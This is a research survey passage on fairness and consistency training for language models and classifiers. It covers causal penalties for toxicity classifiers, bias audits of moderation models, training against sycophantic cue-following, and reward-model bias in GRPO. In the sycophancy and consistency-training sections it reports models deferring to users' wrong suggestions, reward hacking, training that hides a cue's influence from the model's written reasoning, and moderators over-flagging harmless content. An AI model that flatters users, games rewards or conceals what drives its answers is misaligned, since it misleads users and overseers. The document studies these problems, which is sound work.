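Nobody observes both versions of the same text, so the penalty has to compare predictions for different texts. Veitch and colleagues consider two such penalties. A marginal penalty measures how much the distribution of predictions differs between texts with Z = 0 and texts with Z = 1. A conditional penalty makes the same comparison separately for each true label. When Z is a protected attribute, the marginal penalty pushes the model towards demographic parity and the conditional penalty pushes it towards equalised odds.

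They proved that the right choice of penalty depends on how the data arose. If the label causes the text, as when a reviewer's opinion of a film shapes what they write, an invariant predictor satisfies the conditional requirement. For example, suppose that hostile authors wrote 40% of the comments that mention one group and 10% of those that mention another. A classifier that ignores the group word and always recognises hostility will flag 40% of the first set and 10% of the second. The conditional penalty is then zero, but the marginal penalty is positive because the two rates differ by 30 points. To make the rates equal, the classifier would have to miss attacks on one group or flag harmless comments about the other.

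If the text causes the label, the marginal penalty can be the right one. In Veitch and colleagues' example, the task is to predict whether readers will vote a review helpful, and sentiment is the irrelevant feature. Suppose that book reviews tend to be more positive and that people who buy books vote more generously. An invariant predictor uses only aspects of the text that sentiment does not influence, and in their model these are equally common in positive and negative reviews. But among reviews with many votes, the positive ones may have received their votes because book buyers are generous, while the negative ones are more likely to have received them because they are informative. A good predictor would then give the negative ones higher scores, which the conditional penalty would discourage.

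The conditional penalty can still be right when the text causes the label, provided that the association arises from which texts entered the dataset and the irrelevant feature adds no real information.

Experiments on Amazon reviews supported the theory. In one, Veitch and colleagues altered the words "the" and "a" so that they carried an irrelevant signal, in data where the label caused the text. With the conditional penalty, only 1.4% of predictions changed with the signal, compared with 2.8% in the best result for the marginal penalty. In another, where the classifier had to recognise clothing products and sentiment was irrelevant, the marginal penalty made predictions more sensitive to swapped adjectives than they were with no penalty.

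They also tested the classifiers on data where the irrelevant association had changed. In the training data for helpfulness, the label matched the review's sentiment 30% of the time. When it matched 80% of the time in the test data, a classifier trained without a penalty did worse than chance. Classifiers trained with the matching penalty were somewhat less accurate on data like the training set, but their accuracy fell much less on the changed data.

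Toxicity fits neither category neatly. Garg and colleagues' labels came from raters who read the comments, so the text caused the label, which favours the marginal penalty. But a hostile author often chooses both the insult and its target, so the group word is related to the rest of the comment. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their method discards more information than necessary when such common causes exist. If the label is instead taken to record the author's hostility, the conditional penalty fits better. A penalty on counterfactual pairs avoids this choice, but the developer still has to find the asymmetric pairs, whose labels should differ.

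The choice also arises for the reward models used to train language models. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a marginal penalty that makes a reward model's scores similar for responses of different lengths. If longer responses are better on average, the penalty would remove part of that difference in quality from the scores.

### Moderation models in 2025 and 2026

The problem Garg and colleagues described persisted in commercial products. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. When they swapped words for marginalised groups with words for dominant ones, the effect depended on which word was used for the same community. "Gay" raised the hate score by an average of 0.24, while the broader label "LGBTQ+" raised it by only 0.05.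 The services also missed between a third and three quarters of the hateful statements in a dataset of mostly implicit hate, which often contains no slur or other obvious signal.

More recent language models make fewer errors of this kind, but some miss hateful statements about one group more often than about others. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four models on 421 sentence templates, each filled in with seven groups. Each template had the same correct label whichever group it named. All four models exceeded 95% balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hateful and non-hateful sentences. Yet Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often.

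The models' explanations suggest that they applied a different standard to attacks on women. In 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 Preview missed an attack on women, it described the statement as personal dislike or as not targeting a group, although it cited protected status when the same words were about someone else. Such explanations may not reflect how a model reached its decision. Wang and Song then added a definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic. The gap for women remained, and one model began to miss attacks on immigrants, whom the definition did not mention.

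Differences in false alarms mostly disappeared when Wang and Song compared identical sentences, which matters for interpreting audits of ordinary text. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examined web sentences that at least one training-data filter had flagged. Llama-Guard, a moderation model, judged 38.1% of those mentioning transgender people unsafe, compared with 21.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. For Qwen3Guard the figures were 68.3% and 43.6%. These sentences differed in more than the group they named, so the word alone may not explain the gap. Still, two annotators would have kept 91.3% of the content that such models flagged in a sample of 500 sentences, so the flags were often unjustified by human standards.

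A small gap between groups is not enough to make a moderator useful, because a model that flags nearly everything or nearly nothing will usually give the same answer when someone swaps a group word. In Hu's (2026) *Safety-Flag*, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless content, while OLMo-2-7B flagged only 10% of it but missed 54% of harmful content.

Even when no group term is swapped, a classifier needs to distinguish between uses of the same word, because a reclaimed slur can express solidarity in one post and contempt in another. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight language-model systems on 300 posts that members of the affected communities had labelled. The systems' agreement with those labels ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. WildGuard, a model designed for moderating conversations with AI, flagged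 every reclaimed use.

Chance and Chang also amended the policy of another moderation model, ShieldGemma, to state that reclaimed language is not a violation. The model's estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. They interpret this as the model becoming more lenient in general rather than reading the posts better. The larger drop for reclaimed uses suggests the model was slightly selective, but the instruction also made it more likely to miss real abuse.

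## Questions with a suggested answer in the prompt

A language model can treat two people differently because one of them stated an opinion. Suppose two users ask a model whether (A) Saturn or (B) Jupiter has more known moons. The first asks only the question, and the model gives the wrong answer, B, on 5% of attempts. The second adds "I believe the answer is B", and the model answers B on 40% of attempts. The added sentence is a cue, meaning text that suggests an answer without giving valid evidence for it. Sycophancy is researchers' term for the tendency to go along with a user's views.

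Consistency training treats a prompt that suggests an answer and the same prompt without the suggestion as a counterfactual pair, and trains the model to behave on the first as it does on the second. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that each answer can look reasonable by itself and that the fault appears only when someone compares the two. Ordinary training scores one answer at a time, so it can miss this fault, and training on human preferences can even reward agreement with the user.

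The toxicity classifier gave each comment a single number, but a language model writes paragraphs, so the developer has to decide which part of its behaviour should match across prompts.

### What the training matches

The simplest choice is the text of the response. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, had GPT-3.5 answer clean questions with step-by-step reasoning. They then fine-tuned it to write the same responses when the prompt contained a cue. If x is the clean prompt, x′ the cued prompt and y the original model's response to x, the loss is

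loss = −log P(y | x′).

Suppose y is just "A" for the question about moons. With the cue, the model gives A with probability 0.60, so the loss is 0.51. The loss falls to 0.05 once that probability reaches 0.95, its value on the clean prompt.

Chua and colleagues trained a model on one kind of cue, a suggested answer, in 64 wordings. The prompts suggested an option at random, so the suggestion was sometimes right. They measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt suggested it. They also trained a control model by the same amount on its own answers to prompts without cues.

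| Kind of cue | Before training (points) | Control | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of the two options | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of eight kinds not used in training | 43 | 38 | 27 |

Training reduced the effect of the trained cue by 86% and that of the other cues by 37% on average. About a third of the 37% reduction also appeared in the control, so that part came from extra training and not from the paired prompts. When the suggestion was always worded the same way, the average reduction for the other cues was only 20%. Training had almost no influence on the effect of option order, perhaps because there is no piece of text for the model to ignore.

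Another option is to match the model's internal computation. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, worked with the residual stream, the running set of numbers that each layer of a language model reads and adds to. They first overwrote these numbers on cued prompts with the numbers from the clean versions, without any training. Gemma 2 2B then resisted the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, compared with 49% before. Overwriting a single layer gave 65%. They then trained models to produce the clean numbers unaided, with the loss

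loss = average over layers and tokens of ‖h(x′) − h₀(x)‖²,

where h is the activation in the model being trained and h₀ the one in the original model. The average covers only the tokens that both prompts share at the end. If the cue comes first, that is the whole question. If the cue comes last, it is only a few closing tokens. This method reduced sycophancy about as well as matching the text, in open models and in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

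Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, matched attention instead. An attention head spreads a total weight of 1 over the earlier tokens, and the weights determine how much information the head takes from each. The loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the weights on the clean and cued prompts, averaged over heads, tokens and layers:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), with M = ½(P + Q).

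KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and it is zero when they match. If a head splits its weight 0.5 and 0.5 between two words on the clean prompt but 0.9 and 0.1 on the cued one, the KL divergence of the cued weights from the clean ones is about 0.37 nats. On one held-out test, averaged over five models, this training left only 1.9% of the original bias, much less than matching text left. Matching the residual stream did best on another test, leaving 3%.

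Matching text also teaches a model not to mention a cue, because the response to a clean prompt never mentions one. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* by Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), two models mentioned cues less often after this training, even on questions where the cue still changed their answer. This makes a cue's influence harder to detect by reading a model's reasoning, which was already a problem with the hiring models that never mentioned race in theirs.

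Imran and colleagues therefore matched only how often the model gives the suggested answer. They sampled many responses to each prompt and used reinforcement learning with the reward

reward = −(p − p₀) × (T − p).

Here p is the share of responses to the cued prompt that give the suggested answer, p₀ is the share for the clean prompt, and T is 1 if the response gives that answer and 0 otherwise. In the example, p is 0.40 and p₀ is 0.05. A response of B gets a reward of −0.35 × 0.60 = −0.21, and a response of A gets −0.35 × −0.40 = +0.14. When p equals p₀, every response gets zero. The rest of the response does not affect the reward, so the model can still mention the cue.

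The models were trained on prompts with distracting arguments for a wrong option, then tested on five other kinds of cue. On Llama 3.1 8B, matching rates and matching text were equally effective at reducing the influence of the other cues. On GPT OSS 20B, only matching rates reduced it, because matching text made the model more likely to stick to a wrong answer planted earlier in the conversation. Matching rates mostly preserved mentions of the cue, although GPT OSS mentioned the trained cue less. Matching rates needed only 64 questions, compared with at least 2,000 for matching text, but used 256 sampled responses per question.

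Reinforcement learning also lets the model practise on its own writing. When a developer matches text, the model studies responses that it wrote without the cue, and never sees what it would write with the cue present. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, had the model respond to the cued prompt and used a frozen copy, shown the clean prompt, to score each token:

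penalty = log P(token | cued prompt) − log P₀(token | clean prompt).

In the example, the penalty is log(0.40 / 0.05) = 2.08 for an answer of B and log(0.60 / 0.95) = −0.46 for an answer of A. The average penalty is 0.56, and it falls to zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. Across three models, users' wrong suggestions succeeded 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after training on fixed text and 8.1% after this on-policy version. Training on fixed text also made some models worse at other tasks, in one case lowering a mathematics test score by 28 points, while the on-policy version largely avoided such losses.

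### The model's own answer as the standard

None of these methods requires knowing the right answer, which is useful when a model's reasoning is convincing but its answer is wrong. Chua and colleagues found that 27.2% of GPT-3.5's responses to one set of cued questions were wrong but gave coherent reasoning for the suggested option. A human rater could easily accept such reasoning. Consistency training reduced the figure to 15.1% without using human raters.

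Consistency training also keeps the targets up to date, because the developer generates them again instead of reusing a fixed collection of model answers. Irpan and colleagues describe two ways such a collection becomes outdated. The developer may change its guidelines, so that the old answers reflect an abandoned policy, or the answers may come from a weaker model and make the new one less capable. Irpan and colleagues tested the second problem by training newer models on targets from GPT-3.5. Every model did worse than with fresh targets, except that the smallest tied on sycophancy.

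The weakness is that the model is trained to match its answer to the clean prompt, even if that answer is biased. Suppose a model that grades essays takes off one point for African American English and another when the prompt says that the writer is Black. Training it to give the same grade as it does when the prompt doesn't mention race removes the second deduction but keeps the first.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, showed that consistency training can make sycophancy worse. They fine-tuned models on exchanges in which users proposed correct answers to arithmetic problems and the model confirmed them. The models then confirmed wrong answers too. Consistency training then increased sycophancy by an average of 18.8 percentage points when it matched activations and 10.0 points when it matched text. Matching activations lowered sycophancy in only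 2 of 20 runs. Matching text lowered it in 7, so its average increase could be due to chance.

The same two methods cut reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, by 55.2 and 48.5 points. Africa and Mani suggest that reward hacking took many forms and broke down when prompts changed, whereas the sycophantic models praised and agreed in much the same way whatever the prompt. They add that the models' answers to clean prompts were often already sycophantic. This is a reasonable explanation of why sycophancy persisted, but a weaker one of why it increased.

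Consistency training may be less risky for ordinary chat models. In a comparison of Llama models, it raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in versions without instruction training and lowered it by only 0.2 points in instruction-trained versions. A developer can therefore reduce the risk by first correcting a bias in the clean answers, but only if they know about the bias.

### Facts about a teacher

Consistency training can impose equal treatment when the cue is a fact about a person. In *Mitigating LLM biases toward spurious social contexts using direct preference optimization*, Nam and Demszky (2026) asked models to rate teaching from transcripts of American classrooms, which experts had already scored. They kept the transcript the same but added a sentence about the teacher, which might mention a graduate degree and a prestigious certificate, or a more modest qualification.

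The table shows how much the added information changed ratings of instructional support, which range from 1 to 7. The first two rows compare favourable facts with unfavourable ones, the third compares a white woman with a Black man, and the last compares a high rating from the user with a low one.

| Added information | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | GPT-5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
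| Teacher's experience | +0.91 | +0.41 | +0.66 | +0.30 |
| Teacher's formal education | +1.48 | +0.50 | +0.93 | +0.64 |
| Teacher's race and gender | −0.52 | −0.30 | −0.25 | −0.10 |
| User's own rating | +0.70 | +2.82 | +1.59 | +0.26 |

All four models rated the white woman lower, the same direction of bias that newer models showed in the hiring audits. The more capable models agreed more closely with the experts on plain transcripts but were often more easily swayed. Telling a model to consider only relevant information did not solve the problem.

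Nam and Demszky had each model write one assessment without the added sentence and one with it. They then trained it, with the sentence present, to prefer the neutral assessment:

loss = −log σ(β × [gain of neutral assessment − gain of biased assessment]).

The gain is how much the log-probability of an assessment has risen since training began. β sets the strength of the preference, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. This loss compares only the two assessments, so it can fall while both become less likely, if the biased one falls faster. In practice, models often ended up giving every lesson the same rating, which treats all teachers equally but makes the model useless.

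To prevent this, Nam and Demszky added a second term that rewards the model for predicting the experts' scores. In four small open models, the combined method reduced bias by 84% on average and improved the rank correlation with the experts by 52%. The training sentences covered only teachers' experience, while the tests also covered the other kinds of information. But the second term needs expert labels, so the method loses the main advantage of consistency training. Pres and colleagues likewise recommend combining consistency with some reference to the truth.

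Someone also had to decide that a teaching certificate is irrelevant. Nam and Demszky accept that certified teachers may teach better, but argue that the rating of a transcript should not depend on the certificate. This is convincing if the rating describes one lesson. A school that used a single lesson to judge a teacher's general ability would have more reason to consider the certificate, which the model would have been trained to ignore.

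### Two sides of a political question

In a pair of political requests, such as one to criticize socialism and one to criticize capitalism, neither request is a neutral baseline for the other. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares responses to such pairs. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to make "a blanket attack on Islam" and offered a narrower critique instead.

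They trained Qwen3-14B with two kinds of reward. On some prompts, the reward depended only on how helpful the response was. On the others, it was

reward = balance × helpfulness.

Another model scored balance by comparing the response with a left-leaning and a right-leaning sample on the same topic, giving the highest score to responses midway between the two. Rewarding only balance lets a model hedge every answer, and rewarding only helpfulness lets it argue for whatever each user wants. Multiplying the balance and helpfulness scores gives an unhelpful answer no reward, however balanced it is.

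| Model | Balanced rhetoric | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (best of seven other models) | 47.4% | 87.6% |

Phan and colleagues call the second measure "Helpfulness Consistency", but it is an average over all responses, so a model that always helped one side and half-helped the other could score 75%. A separate benchmark does compare how a model treats requests from opposing sides. The trained model's score on it rose from 82% to 98%, while the best of the other models scored 91%. The tests used a different judge, GPT-5.5, from the one used in training, but both judges worked from the same list of manipulative techniques.

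Before training, the model's choices between outcomes implied that it valued the lives of every non-white group less than those of white people. After training, the implied values were much closer to equal, as were those for religions, political orientations and public figures. The training targeted political rhetoric, not these choices, so this is better evidence of a general change than the scores on political prompts.

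The standard is still a choice. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that if one sample leans further than the other, the trained model inherits that tilt as its definition of balance. They also note that the midpoint of a dispute need not be where most people agree. Some political pairs may be asymmetric, meaning that one side has better evidence and deserves a more favourable response.

### Four methods on the same questions

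Each of the first four methods came from a different paper with its own models and tests. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) ran all four on the same data, using Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained the models on 1,213 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a suggested answer. The suggestion was right in 239 cases, or about 20%.

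Before each experiment, they wrote down what they expected and how they would score it, in a file they only added to. Of the 27 predictions they scored, 14 were correct. No one outside the project certified the timestamps, and some predictions passed or failed by less than the margin of error. Even so, the record shows which findings they expected and which they noticed afterwards.

All four methods made the trained cue less effective. On Gemma, matching text and matching rates removed at least three quarters of the cases in which a wrong suggestion overturned a right answer, and the other two methods removed about half. The results for Llama were:

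| What the training matched | Fall in following the trained cue (points) | Fall for five other kinds of cue (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Output text | 20.4 | 0.05 |
| Activations | 31.8 | 9.5 |
| Attention | 28.0 | 7.3 |
| Answer rates | 51.3 | 23.3 |

Gupta and colleagues predicted that, on Gemma, matching text would carry over best to other cues, but matching rates did better on both models. On Gemma, however, much of that lead arose because the model answered D on 54% of questions without any cue, and a model that usually answers D will seem to resist suggestions of A, B or C.

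The rankings may not apply to other settings. The models are small by 2026 standards and answered with only a letter, whereas text matching and rate matching were designed for models that reason first. Each method also kept its original settings, so the amount of training differed. The patterns shared by all four methods are more informative than the differences between them.

### Right and wrong suggestions

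A selective model would resist wrong suggestions and still accept right ones. The earlier papers could not test for this because their evaluations used only wrong suggestions. Gupta and colleagues measured the fall in how often wrong suggestions overturned right answers, which they called the harmful drop, and the fall in how often right suggestions corrected wrong answers, the helpful drop. They counted training as selective if the harmful drop was at least 5 points and the helpful drop was no more than half the harmful drop.

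No method came close, and all of them reduced the benefit of right suggestions by more than they reduced the harm of wrong ones. The drop in benefit was 1.10 to 1.32 times the drop in harm on Gemma and 1.24 to 1.36 times on Llama, except for matching text on Llama, where the ratio was 3.55, mainly because the method barely reduced the harm. Gupta and colleagues had predicted that every method would reduce the benefit of right suggestions, and this happened in every run on both models.

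They also compared right and wrong suggestions on the same questions, all of which the model got wrong without help. Before training, the model followed each kind of suggestion more than half the time. Afterwards it followed both far less, and the two drops differed by at most 7 points. This is a strict test because a model that cannot answer a question often cannot tell which suggestion is right, unless it has some partial knowledge.

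Comparing the helpful and harmful drops avoids that problem, because the harmful drop concerns questions the model could answer. A model that kept its own answer when confident and followed the suggestion when unsure would pass this test easily. The trained models instead gave the suggestion less weight in both cases.

This happens because the model can minimise each training loss by ignoring the cue, and none of the losses rewards following a good suggestion. Even when the suggestion was right, the model's clean answer often contradicted it (on 144 of the 239 questions for Gemma and 114 for Llama). On those questions, the training pushed the model towards a wrong answer. According to Gupta and colleagues, Tang and Khanna found a similar decline in two reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, which suggests that it is not limited to small models.

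### Moving the suggestion to the end

During training, the suggestion always came before the question. Gupta and colleagues tested the models with the suggestion in four positions, and most of the improvement disappeared when it came after the answer options. When the suggestion came at the end of the prompt, training to match activations or attention removed less than a tenth of the harmful effect on both models. After training to match text, Llama followed wrong suggestions in that position more often than it had before training.

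Llama trained to match rates had the improvement that shrank least when the suggestion came later in the prompt, but it was still 23 points smaller with the suggestion just after the options than at the front. Gupta and colleagues had wrongly predicted a difference of at least 30 points for every method. To check whether late suggestions were simply more persuasive, they compared suggestions that the original Llama followed about equally often. Among these, training to match activations removed 82% of the effect when the suggestion came before the options and 17% when it came after them.

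The cue's position probably explains part of the Llama results above, since the trained cue was not at the front in two thirds of its test items. When it did come first, every method removed at least 80% of the harmful effect. New wordings in a familiar position made little difference. The models had learned to discount a suggestion in a particular place, much as the toxicity classifier had learned to treat 35 particular words alike.

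The model's internal computation is consistent with this. The same researchers had earlier identified a small set of attention heads, present before any instruction training, through which a cue influences the answer. Some of these heads attend to the suggested letter, and others pass its effect on. For questions where the cue still caused an error after consistency training, Gupta and colleagues reset these heads to the values they would have had without the cue. This corrected between 60% and 91% of the errors, depending on the method and model. Resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%.

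The remaining errors therefore still pass through the original heads. Gupta and colleagues copied attention weights from the trained models into the original ones, one block of layers at a time, to find out what training had changed. For the methods that match activations or attention, copying either of the two blocks before these heads reproduced 49% to 73% of the improvement, while copying the layers after them reproduced at most 8%. Training seems to have weakened the signal before it reached the heads, although attention to the cue fell by only 11% to 14%, and Gupta and colleagues had predicted 30%. The test could not show which layers produced the improvement from matching rates, because that method also trains weights other than the attention weights.

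Irpan et al. and Gautam et al. both concluded that a model learns a different solution when it is trained to match text than when it is trained to match internal states. The new results do not rule that out, since the earlier studies did not examine these heads. But none of the methods removed the route by which a suggestion reaches the answer.

That might leave a model prone to relapse. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned each consistency-trained model for 125 further steps on harmless instructions, and all of them began to follow suggestions more. So did the original models without consistency training. With that general increase subtracted, the relapse on Gemma was too small to distinguish from random variation, and the evidence of relapse on Llama was weak.

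Placing the training suggestions at all four positions in the prompt fixed most of the problem with suggestions at the end, as Gupta and colleagues had predicted. On Llama, though, it halved the improvement for suggestions at the front. It also didn't make the models better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

### The cost of ignoring a reliable source

Suppose a model gives two answers equal probability, and the user's suggestions are right 80% of the time. A perfectly consistent model ignores the suggestions and gets 50 out of 100 such questions right, 30 fewer than if it followed them.

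Always following the user would be a mistake too. If the model is 95% sure of A and the user says B, the probability that B is right is

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.17,

so the model should stay with A. With two options, it should follow the user only when its confidence in its own answer is below 80%. Selectivity in this sense depends on how sure the model is and how reliable the source is, and a target that comes from the clean prompt contains no information about the source.

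Chua and colleagues chose the suggestions in the training data at random, so that they would be correct about as often as a random guess and ignoring them would be the right policy. A model trained this way may also ignore good suggestions from a user who knows the subject.

The lender also lost accuracy by ignoring group membership, but there are moral reasons not to judge applicants by their group's record. No similar objection applies to learning from a well-informed user, so the loss of accuracy is harder to justify here.

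Gupta and colleagues tried to make the targets reflect how reliable the source was. One version adjusted the model's clean probabilities with the calculation above, generalised to more than two options, assuming suggestions were right 80% of the time. On Gemma, the helpful drop was 1.45 times the harmful one, compared with 1.26 for ordinary text matching. Another version used the correct answers to fix targets where the suggestion was right and the model wrong, and discarded the other wrong targets. Its ratio was 1.06. Both versions preserved more of the benefit of good suggestions, but only by leaving more of the harm from bad ones. On Llama, neither clearly reduced the harm.

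The first version may have failed partly because the suggestions were right only about 20% of the time, so targets designed for a reliable source would have taught the model to follow many wrong suggestions. The experiment does not show how the method would work with a source that really was right 80% of the time, or with prompts that let the model tell a reliable source from an unreliable one.

Rewarding correct answers directly is more promising. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Qian Wang and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning on questions where the suggestion was right half the time. Training rewarded the correct answer whether or not it matched the suggestion, and the models still performed well when the suggestion was right. A developer needs known answers to train a model this way, a requirement that consistency training was meant to remove.

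## Reinforcement learning on prompts that differ only in race or gender

Most requests to a chatbot have no single correct answer to reward, so developers train the model on scores from a reward model. The reward model has learned from human preferences and may itself react to a user's race or gender. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, a 2026 Meta study by Demir, Shen and colleagues, found that training on such scores made a small language model treat otherwise identical requests less equally. Each of the four constraints they then tried slowed this change, but none prevented it.

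### Labelling the pairs before training

Demir and colleagues took prompts from four public collections and had a language model write two versions of each, either Black and white or female and male. If the original didn't specify race or gender, the model added a short description. In one pair, a user says "I'm a white person" or "I'm a black person" and asks how to reach a long-term savings goal. This process produced 1,636 pairs for race and 946 for gender. They left another 725 prompts, which had no human subject, unchanged.

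A second language model labelled each pair, following a policy that the researchers had developed with domain experts.

| Label | Pairs | What the two answers should be like | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 1,737 | Same advice, depth and tone | Cooking instructions |
| Dependent | 379 | Different, because race or gender changes the correct answer | Notable female or male filmmakers |
| Agnostic | 466 | Either the same or different | Advice before a blind date |

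The dependent pairs are asymmetric, and the developer can exclude them from the constraint by labelling them in advance. Demir and colleagues acknowledge that the labels depend on contestable value judgements.

Another difficulty is that a program added the mentions of race to prompts that had none, whereas people who mention their race when asking about savings often do so because they think it matters. A model can therefore reasonably treat the mention as a hint about what the user wants, but on an invariant pair this counts as a fault.

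Demir and colleagues started with Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned it on 10,000 prompts from conversations that never referred to a person, to minimize bias at this stage. The resulting model treated the two versions of a prompt much alike, but it was unhelpful. They then used reinforcement learning to try to make it helpful.

### Why scoring within each prompt is not enough

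The reward model came from a family described in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), whose developers curated 26 million comparisons between answers to train it. Training a reward model of this kind minimises

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where r(x, y) is the score for answer y to prompt x, y⁺ is the answer people preferred and y⁻ is the one they rejected. Only the difference between two answers to the same prompt matters. Adding 5 to every score for one prompt would leave the loss unchanged, so scores for different prompts need not share a scale.

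The reinforcement learning method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), does not need a common scale. As *DeepSeekMath* (2024) explains, an earlier method trained an extra model, about as large as the one being improved, to estimate what score to expect. GRPO instead has the model write several answers to the same prompt and uses their average as the standard:

training reward = (score − group average) / group standard deviation.

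Training makes answers with positive rewards more likely and those with negative rewards less likely. A further term penalizes large departures from the starting model. Demir and colleagues used groups of 16 answers.

Suppose a Black user's prompt gets three answers with scores of 4, 5 and 6, and the model has tailored the first to the user's race.

| | Tailored answer | General answer A | General answer B |
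|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Training reward | −1.22 | 0 | 1.22 |
| Score with 1 subtracted from every answer | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Training reward | −1.22 | 0 | 1.22 |
| Score with 3 added to the tailored answer | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Training reward | 1.22 | −1.22 | 0 |

If a reward model scores every answer to a Black user one point lower, training is unaffected because the subtraction cancels. But if it gives higher scores to tailored answers, the worst of the three answers gets the highest score.

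Demir and colleagues checked for both kinds of preference. They sampled answers from the starting model, kept those with no racial or gendered words to swap, and scored each one under both versions of its prompt.

| | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain under the white or male prompt | +0.243 | +0.236 |
| Share of comparisons in which that prompt scored higher | 69.0% | 73.8% |
| Gain for answers written to the white or male prompt | +0.331 | +0.379 |
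| Gain for answers written to the Black or female prompt | +0.153 | +0.088 |

The last two rows average to a constant preference of about 0.24 for white and male prompts. Half the difference between them is the own-prompt bonus, the extra score an answer gets under the prompt it was written for, which is about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender.

The constant preference is larger, but GRPO cancels it. The own-prompt bonus matters because some answers presumably earn a larger bonus than others, and GRPO reinforces those answers. The measured bonus may also understate the problem, because the test excluded every answer that mentioned the user's group and the starting model barely tailored its answers.

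### Bias in other reward models

Reward models differ in which groups they favour. Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, added statements such as "I am a woman" to the start of otherwise identical answers. A reward model trained on legal advice from Reddit scored an answer higher with that statement than without it 98.8% of the time. When they added the statement only to the worse of two answers, the model's accuracy at picking the better one fell by 18 percentage points from 79%.

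Across the Reddit datasets, reward models favoured "woman" over "man" and tended to favour "black" over "white". On an Anthropic dataset of machine-written answers, they preferred answers with no such statement and tended to favour "white" over "black". Kumar and colleagues also tested the underlying language models before preference training. Their biases differed at first but became similar after training on the same kind of data, so the preference data were probably the main source of the reward models' biases.

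People rarely begin an answer this way, so the test measures how sensitive a reward model is, not how often it treats real users unfairly. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) comes closer to ordinary use by changing the user's description while keeping the answer the same. Of three reward models, one gave its highest scores when the user was distressed and vulnerable, while another gave its lowest scores for the same user. A developer who picks a reward model for its general quality may therefore unknowingly pick which users it favours.

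### Four constraints on the same example

Demir and colleagues left the reward model unchanged but changed how training used its scores. An invented example helps to compare their four methods. Suppose half the answers to each version of a prompt are tailored to the user's group and half are general. A tailored answer scores 10 under its own prompt and 2 under the other, while a general answer scores 5 under both. Within each prompt, the average is 7.5 and the standard deviation is 2.5, so ordinary GRPO gives tailored answers a reward of +1 and general ones −1.

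**Response matching** compares the model's wording under the two prompts:

loss = GRPO loss + λ × average over tokens of JSD(q, q′).

Here q and q′ are the model's next-token probabilities under the two prompts, given the same preceding text, and JSD is the divergence used earlier to match attention. Demir and colleagues set λ to 0.1. Consistency training also matches outputs, but it treats one of the two prompts as the clean version, and here neither prompt is.

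This penalty discourages even harmless differences, such as using "he" instead of "she". It also misses important ones, because small differences add up over a long answer. If the two prompts lead to a different token just 1% of the time, the chance of getting the same 500-token answer is below 1%. Once an answer has begun to discuss gender, the text so far makes further discussion of it likely under either prompt, so the penalty does little to stop it.

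The other three methods compare scores, which allows answers to differ in wording. **Reward symmetrization** scores each answer under both prompts and takes the average:

paired score = ½ × [r(x, y) + r(x′, τ(y))].

The function τ (tau) swaps words such as "she" and "he" or "black" and "white" in an answer so that it fits the other prompt. Its fixed rules leave phrases such as "White House" unchanged but cannot change names.

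In the example, a tailored answer averages 6 and a general one 5. The tailored answer still scores higher, and GRPO rescales the scores to rewards of +1 and −1, as before. Demir and colleagues use the same scores to make the point that averaging does not penalise the gap between 10 and 2. Averaging would help if the tailored answer scored 7 and 2, because its average would then fall below 5. It also does not discourage remarks about gender that score well under both prompts.

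**Reward expectation matching** penalises a gap between the two prompts' average scores, μ and μ′:

loss = ½ × (μ − μ′)².

To use this in GRPO, Demir and colleagues convert it into a correction for each answer:

training reward = GRPO reward − α × (μ − μ′) × (score − μ).

They set α to 0.1 and estimate the averages from the sampled answers, leaving out the answer being scored where necessary. If answers to the male prompt score higher, the correction slows learning on that prompt and speeds it up on the female one.

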